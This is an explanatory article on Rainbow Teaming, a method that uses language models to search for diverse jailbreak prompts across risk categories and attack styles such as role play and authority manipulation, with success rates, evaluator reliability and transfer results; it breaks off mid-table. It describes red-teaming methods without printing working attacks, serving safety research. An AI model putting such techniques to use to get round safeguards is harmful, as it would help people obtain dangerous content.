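# Rainbow Teaming: searching for diverse adversarial prompts against language models

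## What problem was Rainbow Teaming meant to solve, and where did the idea come from?

Rainbow Teaming is a method for finding weaknesses in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One language model writes prompts meant to make another model respond unsafely, and a program keeps the most effective prompt so far for each combination of harm type and attack style. Twelve researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford developed it.

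*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) came out as a preprint in February 2024, with experiments on Llama 2, Meta's openly downloadable model. Samvelyan and colleagues gave a talk on it at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. A revision in July 2024 added Llama 3, Meta's next model, which the abstract for the talk had not mentioned. Samvelyan and colleagues presented the final version as a poster at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, on 11 December 2024.

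### Red teaming and how people score it

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the faults. The term came to AI from the armed forces and computer security, a history traced by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes red teaming as a structured approach in which the tester takes the viewpoint of an opponent or critic.

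People who test language models mainly use adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to draw an unsafe, biased or wrong answer. The wording often matters as much as the request. A model that refuses a plain question may answer it when it is framed as role-play or full of misspellings.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that elicit an answer an evaluator classifies as unsafe. The rate depends on the evaluator, and Samvelyan and colleagues used two. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether an answer was unsafe in any way. With Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, they counted an attack as successful only if the answer broke the rule for the prompt's assigned risk category. A prompt filed under fraud that elicits a hateful answer can therefore succeed under GPT-4 and fail under Llama Guard. In some tests, they sampled four answers to each prompt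 and counted a success if any of the four was unsafe, which can only raise the rate.

The rate also doesn't measure variety. A hundred rewordings of one trick could score 100% even if a dozen other tricks went untried.

### What the earlier methods lacked

People can write varied attacks by hand, but the work is slow and expensive and must be repeated for every new model. Researchers had been automating it since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues had one language model write test inputs for another. Samvelyan and colleagues objected that with this approach, the attacks become much more alike as their success rate rises.

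Two newer methods, PAIR and TAP, have a language model rewrite a prompt repeatedly until the model under test produces a harmful response. Both need a person to describe each harmful behaviour first. Other methods require training a special attacker model, or access to the internals of the model under test, which outsiders do not have for closed commercial systems. Still others rely on a single fixed trick.

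This account of competing methods comes from the Rainbow Teaming paper itself, and Rainbow Teaming also needs human input, because someone has to choose the categories. But a person only has to write twenty labels, ten for risk categories and ten for attack styles, to create a hundred combinations for the method to fill.

The authors wanted variety because a developer who tests only a few tricks will miss weaknesses elsewhere, and a developer who trains a model on those few tricks has little reason to expect protection against others. They presented the method as a complement to manual red teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues). The demand for automation has lasted. For example, CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in other language models automatically.

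### Searching for many good solutions at once

An ordinary search algorithm returns the single best solution it can find. When it searches for prompts that elicit unsafe answers and one trick works well, it tends to settle on that trick. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and that differ from one another.

The definition needs two functions. For any candidate solution x, the fitness f(x) is a number for how good it is, and the descriptor d(x) records what kind of solution it is. For every descriptor z, the search looks for

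x\*(z) = the x with d(x) = z that maximises f(x).

The search optimises each kind of solution separately, so it keeps a mediocre solution of a rare kind even when a far better solution of another kind exists.

Rainbow Teaming builds on a simple algorithm of this type called MAP-Elites. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) explain it with the example of finding the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. Speed is the fitness, and height and weight make up the descriptor. A small version might have four cells, one for each combination of short or tall and light or heavy.

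1. Generate some random designs, measure each one, and put it in the cell where its height and weight belong. If two land in the same cell, keep the faster.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy the robot in it, and change the copy at random.
3. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight, and find its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or holds a slower robot, the copy goes in and any old occupant goes out. Otherwise discard the copy.
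5. Go back to step 2 until the time or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the random start yields a tall, light robot that moves at 2 metres a second and a short, heavy one that moves at 1. The program copies the tall robot and happens to give the copy a bigger motor. The copy counts as heavy and runs at 3 metres a second, so it takes the empty tall-and-heavy cell. Later the program copies that robot and shortens its legs. The result is short and heavy and runs at 2.5 metres a second, so it replaces the slower original robot in that cell.

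The new best short, heavy robot descends from a tall, light one, so a search confined to short, heavy robots could not have reached it the same way. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which one joint search found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did. Mouret and Clune's own paper was an early draft, and they planned to redo its experiments. Samvelyan and colleagues expected the same approach to work for prompts. A prompt that works for one type of harm may need only small changes to work for another, so each stored prompt can serve as a starting point for the next cell.

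Two limits of MAP-Elites carry over to Rainbow Teaming. Researchers can't tell from an empty cell whether no such solution exists or the search failed to find one. The method also preserves variety only along dimensions chosen in advance. If those dimensions are height and weight, two robots of equal height and weight compete for one cell, however different they are in other respects.

### From mazes to football

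The idea's other source is reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. Agents trained this way often fail in settings slightly different from those they practised in, so the choice of practice settings matters. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with simulated mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Placing the walls at random seldom produces much of a maze. If a second program places them and is rewarded when the agent fails, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing.

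Their solution was to reward the maze-builder for regret, the gap between what the agent achieved in a maze and the best it could have achieved in the same maze. Nobody knows the best possible result in advance, so a second agent stands in for it:

regret = (second agent's reward) − (first agent's reward), both in the same maze.

In a sealed maze neither agent earns any reward, so the regret is zero and the builder gains nothing by sealing it. The builder therefore has to look for mazes that are hard but solvable. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

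Minqi Jiang, a co-author of Rainbow Teaming, also co-wrote the follow-up, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). It replaced the trained maze-builder with a program that generates settings at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and has the agent practise on them again. Oddly, the theory implies that the agent should train on less data. Let p be the share of training that comes from a teacher choosing for maximum regret, with the rest drawn at random, and let the agent's possible scores lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best attainable. This gap closes when p reaches 1, so the agent should learn only from the stored settings, and the random ones should be used only to estimate regret. Calculating true regret requires an oracle that knows the best possible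 score, so in practice the program uses estimates.

Random generation rarely produces a hard maze when the space of possible mazes is large. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore copied high-regret mazes and made small edits, such as adding or removing a wall, using regret as the fitness in an evolutionary search. Starting from empty rooms, the method soon built intricate mazes, and agents trained on them solved nearly all of the unseen test mazes, compared with under 80% for the earlier replay method. The method assumes that a small edit to a high-regret maze will usually give another high-regret maze, an assumption much like the stepping-stone bet. Five of the paper's seven authors later co-wrote the Rainbow Teaming paper. Both the evolutionary method and the replay method remain in use, for instance in *Mitigating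 Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which deals with agents that learn the wrong goal in training.

These methods stored whatever settings had the highest regret and reserved no place for different kinds of setting. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID; Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024), published in January 2024, a month before Rainbow Teaming, introduced the grid. It applied MAP-Elites to TiZero, a program that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of large-scale training. The grid divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and a further axis held 51 reference players: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. At each step, MADRID took a stored arrangement of players and ball, shifted the positions slightly at random, and let play run briefly. The fitness was estimated regret,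 meaning how much better the reference player did against TiZero than TiZero did against itself from the same starting position.

In about 90% of the situations the search found, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to offside teammates, shot into its own goal, and failed to stop an opponent who walked past three defenders. These are hand-picked worst cases, so they don't show how often such blunders would happen in an ordinary match. On random arrangements, the estimated regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero was still the stronger player there. A version of the search that drew every new arrangement from scratch kept pace at first but then fell behind, which is decent evidence that stepping stones help, at least in football.

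The Rainbow Teaming paper names MADRID as its direct inspiration. The two methods are similar, with prompts replacing arrangements of players and a language model replacing TiZero. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), covers them in successive chapters.

Jiang was third of five authors on MADRID and eighth of twelve on Rainbow Teaming. Samvelyan, Sharath Chandra Raparthy and Andrei Lupu were joint lead authors of Rainbow Teaming and are the contacts for the paper. The conference version of Rainbow Teaming lists Jiang under both Meta and University College London. In the thesis, Samvelyan thanks Jiang, Roberta Raileanu and Jack Parker-Holder for mentorship and continued collaboration. Jiang appears to have made no public comment on Rainbow Teaming. Imbue's podcast interview with him, *Minqi Jiang, UCL* (2022), covers his interest in simulators and open-ended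 systems but predates the paper by well over a year.

### Does the fitness score coincide with regret?

In an appendix to the Rainbow Teaming paper, Samvelyan and colleagues connect the method to this older work. They write that the method's fitness score, the probability Llama Guard gives that an answer is unsafe, "coincides with regret", because a high score implies that some other prompt would draw a less undesirable answer.

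As it stands, the argument doesn't work. Regret compares decisions made in the same setting. Here the prompt is the setting and the answer is the decision, so the model's answer should be compared with a better answer to the same prompt. Comparing it with a milder answer to a different prompt is like comparing an agent's performance in one maze with its performance in an easier one.

The score f equals the regret if the model can always refuse, Llama Guard rates a refusal as certainly safe, and only safety counts. The best available answer then scores 1 for safety and the actual answer scores 1 − f, so the regret is 1 − (1 − f) = f. But the best attainable result is then the same for every prompt, which removes most of the point of using regret. In the mazes, regret steered the search away from hopeless cases. If the model can always refuse, no prompt is hopeless, and seeking high regret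 is the same as seeking the worst answers. Once helpfulness also counts, f no longer equals the regret, because refusing a harmless question is unhelpful and the score doesn't measure that.

The paper's side experiment on trivia questions comes closer to regret in the original sense, because it compared the tested model's answer with a stronger model's answer to the same question.

The robustness guarantee does not carry over either. Dennis, Jiang and their co-authors proved their results for an agent and a teacher that have reached equilibrium. Rainbow Teaming searches against a fixed model, and its paper offers no theorem for prompts. The guarantee is modest even in unsupervised environment design, the field it comes from. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that it ensures only that regret in all other settings is no higher than in the worst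 ones, so an agent may still do much worse than it could in most of them.

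## How does the search work, step by step?

In the safety experiments, the archive is a ten-by-ten grid. One side lists risk categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud and scams, cybercrime and hacking, and terrorism. Samvelyan and colleagues took six of these from Llama Guard and added four of their own. The other side lists attack styles: slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Each cell holds at most one prompt, along with the answer it received and a fitness score.

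The search uses three language models. The Target is the model under test, the Mutator rewrites prompts, and the Judge decides which of two answers is more harmful. In the paper, the Mutator and the Judge were both versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. The program only sends prompts to the Target and reads its answers, so it needs no access to the Target's internals.

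To start the archive, a language model writes prompts for the risk categories, and the Mutator then rewrites them in the attack styles. Researchers can also start from an existing collection of prompts.

### One iteration

The paper illustrates the loop with a prompt that moves from the cell for "Criminal Planning" and "Role Play" to the cell for "Fraud and Scams" and "Misspellings".

1. The program draws a parent prompt from the archive. Every stored prompt has the same chance. In the example, the draw lands on Criminal Planning and Role Play.
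2. It chooses a destination cell, here Fraud and Scams and Misspellings, using a weighted draw.
3. The Mutator rewrites the parent to fit the new risk category. Its instructions include a few examples, in a template that serves all ten risk categories.
4. The Mutator rewrites the result to fit the new attack style, this time following examples that the researchers wrote by hand for that style.
5. The program measures how much wording the new prompt shares with its parent. If the overlap reaches 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, it discards the new prompt. This happens to about 24% of them.
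6. The program sends the new prompt to the Target and records the answer.
7. If the destination cell is empty, the new prompt goes in. Otherwise the Judge compares the new answer with the stored one. Language models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so the Judge makes the comparison twice in each order and the majority of the four votes decides.
8. If the new answer wins, the new prompt replaces the old one. Otherwise the old prompt stays.

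With more than two dimensions, the Mutator makes one rewrite for each.

The paper includes the Judge's instructions but omits the Mutator's to prevent misuse. The Judge rates an answer as worse if it uses abusive language, encourages illegal acts or gives step-by-step criminal instructions, and as better if it refuses, explains why the request is harmful or suggests ethical alternatives. The Judge receives only the two answers, so a prompt's wording can affect the verdict only through the answer it produces.

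In the paper's example, the final prompt is full of misspellings but keeps its parent's role-play framing. Attack styles can therefore accumulate as prompts move around the grid, so a prompt in the Misspellings column may work for reasons other than its misspellings.

### Why choose the destination first?

Standard MAP-Elites changes a solution, measures the result and then finds the cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and instructs the Mutator to write a prompt that fits it. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for this change.

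A program can measure a robot's height and weight directly, but it would need a classifier to decide whether a prompt counts as emotional manipulation or word play, and classifiers make mistakes. Choosing the cell in advance avoids the need for one. It also stops the Mutator from drifting towards the categories that are easiest to write, which could leave whole rows or columns empty, and the program can make more attempts at cells that still lack an effective prompt.

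However, a cell's label records what the program asked the Mutator to write, which may differ from what the Mutator wrote. The Judge can't check for this because it doesn't receive the prompt or the category. A prompt meant for the fraud row that draws a violent answer can therefore beat one that draws a milder answer about fraud. Llama Guard later checks against the assigned risk category and catches some of these cases, but nothing in the procedure checks the attack style.

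### The sampling rule

The weighted draw for the destination uses the fitness scores. Let F[z] be the fitness of the prompt in cell z, which is its Llama Guard score. The pseudocode sets the chance of choosing cell z as

p(z) ∝ e^(F[z]/t),

where t is a "temperature" that controls how lopsided the draw is. A lower temperature makes it more lopsided, and the experiments used 0.1.

This formula favours cells that already have effective prompts, because e^(F[z]/t) grows with F[z]. But the paper's text and a comment beside the formula in the pseudocode both describe a draw that favours cells with low fitness. Here are the numbers for three cells and a temperature of 0.1:

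| Fitness of cell | Weight, e^(F/0.1) | Chance under the printed formula | Chance with a minus sign, e^(−F/0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 98.1% | 0.1% |

Samvelyan repeats both the formula and the contradictory comment in the doctoral thesis, and the preprint of December 2024 has them too.

Most likely, the authors dropped a minus sign when writing up the method but had it right in their program. The results support this. If an archive early in a run had ten cells at 0.9 and ninety at 0.2, the printed formula would give the ninety weak cells together less than 1% of the attempts. It is hard to see how such a search could fill more than nine cells out of ten with effective prompts, as the authors' searches did. Anyone rebuilding the method from the pseudocode should add the minus sign.

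### Do the stepping stones help?

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether stepping stones help with prompts by running two reduced versions of the method against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat, the variant of Llama 2 trained for conversation.

The No Stepping Stones version writes each candidate from scratch for the risk category, without using the stored prompts, and then applies the attack style. The full method writes prompts this way only at the start. The Same Cell Mutations version rewrites stored prompts, but each rewrite can compete only for its parent's cell. Over 2,000 iterations, the full method reached a higher attack success rate than either version.

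The comparison with No Stepping Stones is fairly clean, because Samvelyan describes the two versions as otherwise identical. The comparison with Same Cell Mutations is less clean, because that version also can't concentrate on weak cells. The program draws parents uniformly, so if every rewrite stays in its parent's cell, the destinations are uniform too. Some of the shortfall may come from this rather than from the ban on moving between cells. A fairer test would have drawn the parents from weak cells.

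### The similarity filter

The filter in step 5 uses BLEU, a measure developed for scoring machine translation. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in one text also appear in another. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares and the texts are equally long, then in its standard form

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

If the parent is "how do I bake a cake" and the rewrite is "how do I bake a pie", five of the rewrite's six words appear in the parent, as do four of its five two-word runs, three of its four three-word runs and two of its three four-word runs. The product of these four fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root is about 0.76. This is above the 0.6 threshold, so the filter would discard the rewrite.

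Rainbow Teaming includes the filter because the categories overlap. Without it, the Mutator can take one effective prompt, change only the topic word and fill many cells with near-copies. The paper compares runs with and without the filter, using GPT-4 to judge success and self-BLEU to measure word overlap across the whole archive, where lower means more varied. It also measures how much the gzip compression program can shrink the archive's text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

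| | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 0.92 | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 0.99 | 0.79 | 6.35 |

The filter lowers the success rate by seven percentage points and nearly halves the overlap. That seems worthwhile for a method meant to produce variety, because an archive of near-copies mostly records the same weakness repeatedly, even with a 99% success rate. The filtered archive also scores better on BERTScore and ROUGE-L, two other similarity measures in the thesis.

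The filter is still crude. In the baking example, changing "do" to "can" as well would leave no shared four-word run, and the score would fall to zero. Misspelling has the same effect, because BLEU treats a misspelled word as a different word. The program also compares each prompt only with its parent, so two near-copies with different parents can sit in neighbouring cells, and a prompt can drift back towards its grandparent's wording. The measured self-BLEU suggests that this doesn't happen often enough to ruin the archive.

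### Why compare answers instead of scoring them?

Samvelyan and colleagues use a Judge to choose between prompts, although the program already computes a Llama Guard score for every prompt it stores and could keep whichever prompt scores higher, as standard MAP-Elites would. They give two reasons. Earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Also, once a stored prompt has the maximum score of 1.0, no new prompt can beat it, even if the new one draws a much more harmful answer.

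The researchers tested a version that used the Llama Guard score in place of the Judge. It did better than the standard version when Llama Guard measured success and worse when GPT-4 did. They call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. When they read the resulting prompts, they also found them to be of lower quality. The scores soon reached their maximum, and after that the archive hardly changed. By contrast, the version with the Judge kept replacing prompts even after it had filled the archive with successful ones.

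The GPT-4 result is the stronger evidence, since neither version used GPT-4 during the search. The continued replacements are harder to interpret. They may mean that the prompts kept getting more effective, as the authors believe, but a Judge that chooses inconsistently between two equally harmful answers will also keep replacing prompts. Taking four votes reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. This experiment started from an existing dataset, Anthropic Harmless, and used slightly different instructions for the Mutator, so its success rates aren't comparable with those elsewhere in the paper.

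Even in the standard version, Llama Guard's scores influence the search by determining which cells get the most attempts, but they don't affect which prompt wins a cell.

### Changing the parts: trivia questions

Samvelyan and colleagues write on their project page that using the method outside safety requires three components: the features that define the grid, a way to rewrite prompts, and a way to rank them. They tried this with trivia, searching for factual questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong.

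The grid had three dimensions: ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where), and ten length ranges from 24 to 96 characters. That makes 400 cells, although the paper's table of settings lists the archive size as 100, perhaps a leftover from the safety experiments. The search started from 256 questions in TriviaQA, a public dataset, and ran for 1,000 iterations. The Mutator changed the topic and question word much as it had changed risk categories and attack styles. For length, the program prompted it to lengthen or shorten the question.

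The ranking needed a bigger change. In the safety experiments, the Judge can compare answers to two different prompts by how harmful they are, but it makes much less sense to ask which of two wrong answers to unrelated questions is more wrong. Rainbow Teaming therefore put each new question to both the Target and a stronger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-chat, called the Oracle. The Judge then decided whether the question was factual and objective and whether the Oracle had answered it better than the Target.

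If both conditions held, the program added the question to the archive with a fitness of 1. If not, it added the question with a fitness of 0.1 as a stepping stone when the cell was empty, and discarded it otherwise. One successful question was about the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The Target answered "USS Enterprise" and the Oracle answered "Pequod".

Samvelyan and colleagues compared this search with a version that wrote every question from scratch.

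| | Mean fitness | Share of cells filled | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Questions from scratch | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Each stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, so the success rate can be calculated from the mean fitness. If the mean covers only the filled cells and s is the share of successful questions, then s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.91, which gives s = 0.90. The same calculation gives about 0.77 for the version without stepping stones. That version left cells empty mainly among the short questions, perhaps because shortening a question that already works is easier than writing a good one in 30 characters.

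This is useful support for stepping stones because it comes from a different task with a different way of ranking. But a question counts as a success when another language model rates the Oracle's answer above the Target's, without checking against a correct answer, so the search can't detect a mistake that the Oracle and the Target share.

### What a run costs

Each iteration takes two calls to the Mutator, one to the Target and four to the Judge. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations, which makes 14,000 calls, not counting the Llama Guard scoring. Each call handles a batch of prompts.

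The paper gives a batch size of 16 for most experiments in one place and 32 for the safety experiments in another. A safety run therefore generated either 32,000 or 64,000 candidate prompts to fill 100 cells, which is several hundred for each prompt in the final archive. The authors suggest also keeping prompts from earlier stages of a run, which could make the dataset about ten times larger.

A typical run took around two days. The researchers had access to between 128 and 256 A100s, Nvidia chips for data centres, but don't report how many each run used. They acknowledge that simpler attack methods need far less computing and argue that this makes Rainbow Teaming less attractive to people who want to misuse it. Four of the seven model calls in each iteration go to the Judge, so a model that could give a reliable verdict in one call would cut the total to four.

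## How often did the attacks succeed, and did training on them make a model safer?

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each of four small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 2,000 iterations per run. GPT-4 then labelled the model's answer to each of the 100 stored prompts as safe or unsafe. On average, about 92% of the prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chatbot built on Llama 2.

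Larger models did no better at resisting the attacks, whose success rate was at least 90% on the versions of Llama 2-chat with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first preprint gave 84% and 87% for these two, but the authors later changed parts of the setup, for instance by writing the starting prompts from scratch instead of taking them from an existing dataset.

A rate of 92% means roughly that the search found at least one working attack for 92% of the combinations of harm and style. It is not the share of all attempted attacks that worked, because each stored prompt was selected from several hundred candidates for its combination.

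The standard for a successful attack was also low. GPT-4's instructions covered any language on the ten risk topics that could be considered offensive, harmful, illegal or inappropriate. One prompt in the paper's sample archive asks for an ode to pickpocketing. A cheerful poem could count as a success, and so could usable instructions for a fraud.

The researchers did not release their code or data with the paper because they were still weighing the risk of misuse, but their project page now links to a downloadable archive. Other researchers who later rebuilt the method got lower success rates.

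### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is text that an operator places before the user's message to set the model's behaviour. The models in the main experiment had none, but Samvelyan and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-chat 7B with each of two system prompts. The first told the model only to be as helpful as possible. The second, which Meta originally shipped with Llama 2, also told it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

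| System prompt | Success rate, GPT-4 | Success rate, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpful only | 82% | 93% |
| Meta's original safety prompt | 51% | 74% |

A paragraph of instructions therefore blocked a large share of the attacks without any training. But Meta withdrew this safety prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. The prompt also gave less protection against the later version of the search. In the first preprint, the success rates with the prompt were only 29% and 45%, so another search might exceed 51%.

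The two evaluators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, differ by 3 percentage points without a system prompt and by 23 with the safety prompt. Llama Guard gave the higher numbers, which is odd because it counted only harm in the assigned category and should have given lower ones. Either Llama Guard flags harmless answers or GPT-4 misses harmful ones.

### How far can the evaluators be trusted?

To check the classifiers, four of the authors labelled 100 answers by hand. The answers came from searches against Llama 2-chat 7B and 70B, with and without the safety prompt. The labellers used Llama Guard's definitions of harm and did not know the mix of answers or the success rates the classifiers had given.

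The human labellers judged 70% of the answers unsafe on average, with an uncertainty of 6 points. GPT-4 judged 66% unsafe, and Llama Guard 77%.

Two people agreed on 83% of the answers, and a person agreed with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that the classifiers can stand in for human judgement. However, two raters who both call most answers unsafe will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

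κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For GPT-4 and a human, chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.564, so κ = (0.81 − 0.564)/(1 − 0.564), or about 0.56. The other values in this table come from the same calculation, using the published averages. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Pair of raters | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa (approximate) |
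|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 83% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and a human | 81% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard and a human | 78% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 79% | 0.49 |

After the correction, GPT-4 still looks nearly as good as a second person, but Llama Guard looks weaker. With only 100 answers, part of that difference could be due to chance.

Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for prompts that would get a model to help with cyberattacks. The grid combined ten attack tactics from MITRE, an organisation that catalogues hackers' methods, with ten ranges of prompt length. After only 200 iterations, an automatic test called CyberSecEval classified all 100 prompts as successful for each of four target models. Human experts put the success rate lower, at 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B (Meta's programming model), and 80% for the larger version of each.

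In this experiment, the search and the automatic test used the same pair of models to decide what was malicious. A perfect score is much less impressive when the search has been selecting for it, and Samvelyan and colleagues call for a better test. In the main safety experiment, a Llama 2 model chose which prompts to keep, and a different model, GPT-4, measured success afterwards.

That separation helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It compared the verdicts of four automatic judges, including a later version of Llama Guard, with 6,642 human labels for answers that five common attack methods had drawn from four open models. The judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. They also tended to fail on the same answers, so one judge is a limited check on another.

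These results don't carry over directly to Rainbow Teaming, which was not among the five attacks. The labelled answers were also unusually hard to judge, because another classifier had flagged them all as harmful and people agreed with it only 22% of the time. An evaluator may do much better on an ordinary mix of answers that includes plain refusals.

Still, the audit shows that any method with many attempts gives a judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for these false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

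Samvelyan and colleagues used a mild form of this rule in their tests on JailbreakBench and on transfer between models, where a prompt succeeded if any of four answers was unsafe. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in four is

1 − (1 − q)⁴.

A 10% error rate per answer then becomes 34% per prompt. The real increase is probably smaller, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another and a classifier will tend to get them all right or all wrong. The rule does make practical sense, since real users can also ask again.

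*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, found similar trouble with Llama Guard. Human checks showed that it marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models. The 92% figure is therefore best read as "most cells", and the difference between 92% and 98% is too small to rank the models. When Llama Guard judged four answers per prompt, the search scored 95% on Llama 2 and 93% on the supposedly weaker Vicuna.

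### Attacking a fixed list of requests

In the main experiment, the search could choose any request within a risk category. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a harder task, with requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours. They combined each behaviour with their ten attack styles to get 1,000 prompts and compared the results with PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt for one request. They tested the published version of PAIR and a version that used Rainbow Teaming's Mutator to write 2,000 prompts.

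| | PAIR, published version | PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's Mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, benchmark's classifier | not given | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviours elicited, benchmark's classifier | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | not given | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviours elicited, Llama Guard | not given | 11 | 41 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | not given | 0.74 | 0.51 |

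Rainbow Teaming did best on every available measure, using half as many prompts as the second version of PAIR. But the results depended more on the classifier than on the attack method. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. By the benchmark classifier's count, fewer than 1% of the prompts worked, and Rainbow Teaming led the published version of PAIR by three behaviours out of 100.

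PAIR was also fairly easy to beat on Llama 2. Chao and colleagues, who introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), reported a 50% success rate on two GPT models and 73% on Google's Gemini, but PAIR struggled with Llama 2. *JailbreakBench* (2024) lists a much stronger attack, which combines a prompt template with random search and succeeded on 90% of the behaviours with Llama 2. Beating PAIR therefore does not show that Rainbow Teaming is the most effective attack on Llama 2, though the settings may differ from those in the Rainbow Teaming paper and a single template offers little variety.

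Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are between measurements of different things. Rainbow Teaming's results illustrate this, since it had a 92% success rate when it could pick its own requests but elicited 7 of 100 behaviours when the benchmark picked them. When it picks its own, the search can keep whichever request in a category the model is most likely to answer. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to find a prompt for a particular behaviour.

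Developers can learn a lot from the open-search number if they want to know whether a model will ever say something unsafe about weapons, but they need the fixed-list number if they are worried about one dangerous capability.

### Do the prompts work on other models?

Samvelyan and colleagues took three finished archives for each of the four original targets and tried the prompts on the other models and on GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model they had never queried during the search. This table gives the success rates measured with Llama Guard, counting the worst of four answers.

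| Prompts found against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts kept about half their original success rate when moved to another model, with a range from 1% to 93%. Prompts found against the Llama models usually worked on Mistral and Vicuna, but those found against Mistral and Vicuna mostly failed on the Llama models. This is probably because a search against a weakly defended model can fill its archive with simple attacks, with little need for better ones. Shared ancestry mattered less, since only 3% of the prompts found against Vicuna worked on Llama 2-chat, even though Vicuna descends from Llama 2.

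A well-defended open model is a better stand-in for testing a closed model than a poorly defended one. Prompts found against Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 12% for those found against Mistral. Each archive is also specific to the model it was built against. An archive from Mistral would make Llama 2 look almost perfectly safe, although a search aimed at Llama 2 succeeded in nearly every cell.

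One closed model is too few to support the inference Samvelyan and colleagues draw from the 66%, that open and closed models do not differ significantly. The four sets of prompts averaged 42% on GPT-4o, which places it between the two Llama models and the two weaker ones.

### Training on the prompts

A developer who has found hundreds of working attacks can use them as training data. To test this, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives of 100 prompts each. They set aside three archives for testing. For the 1,200 prompts in the other twelve, they had Llama 2-chat 70B write safe refusals, using a system prompt written for the purpose. They then trained the 7B model to give those refusals, a process called supervised fine-tuning.

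| Measure | Before training | After training |
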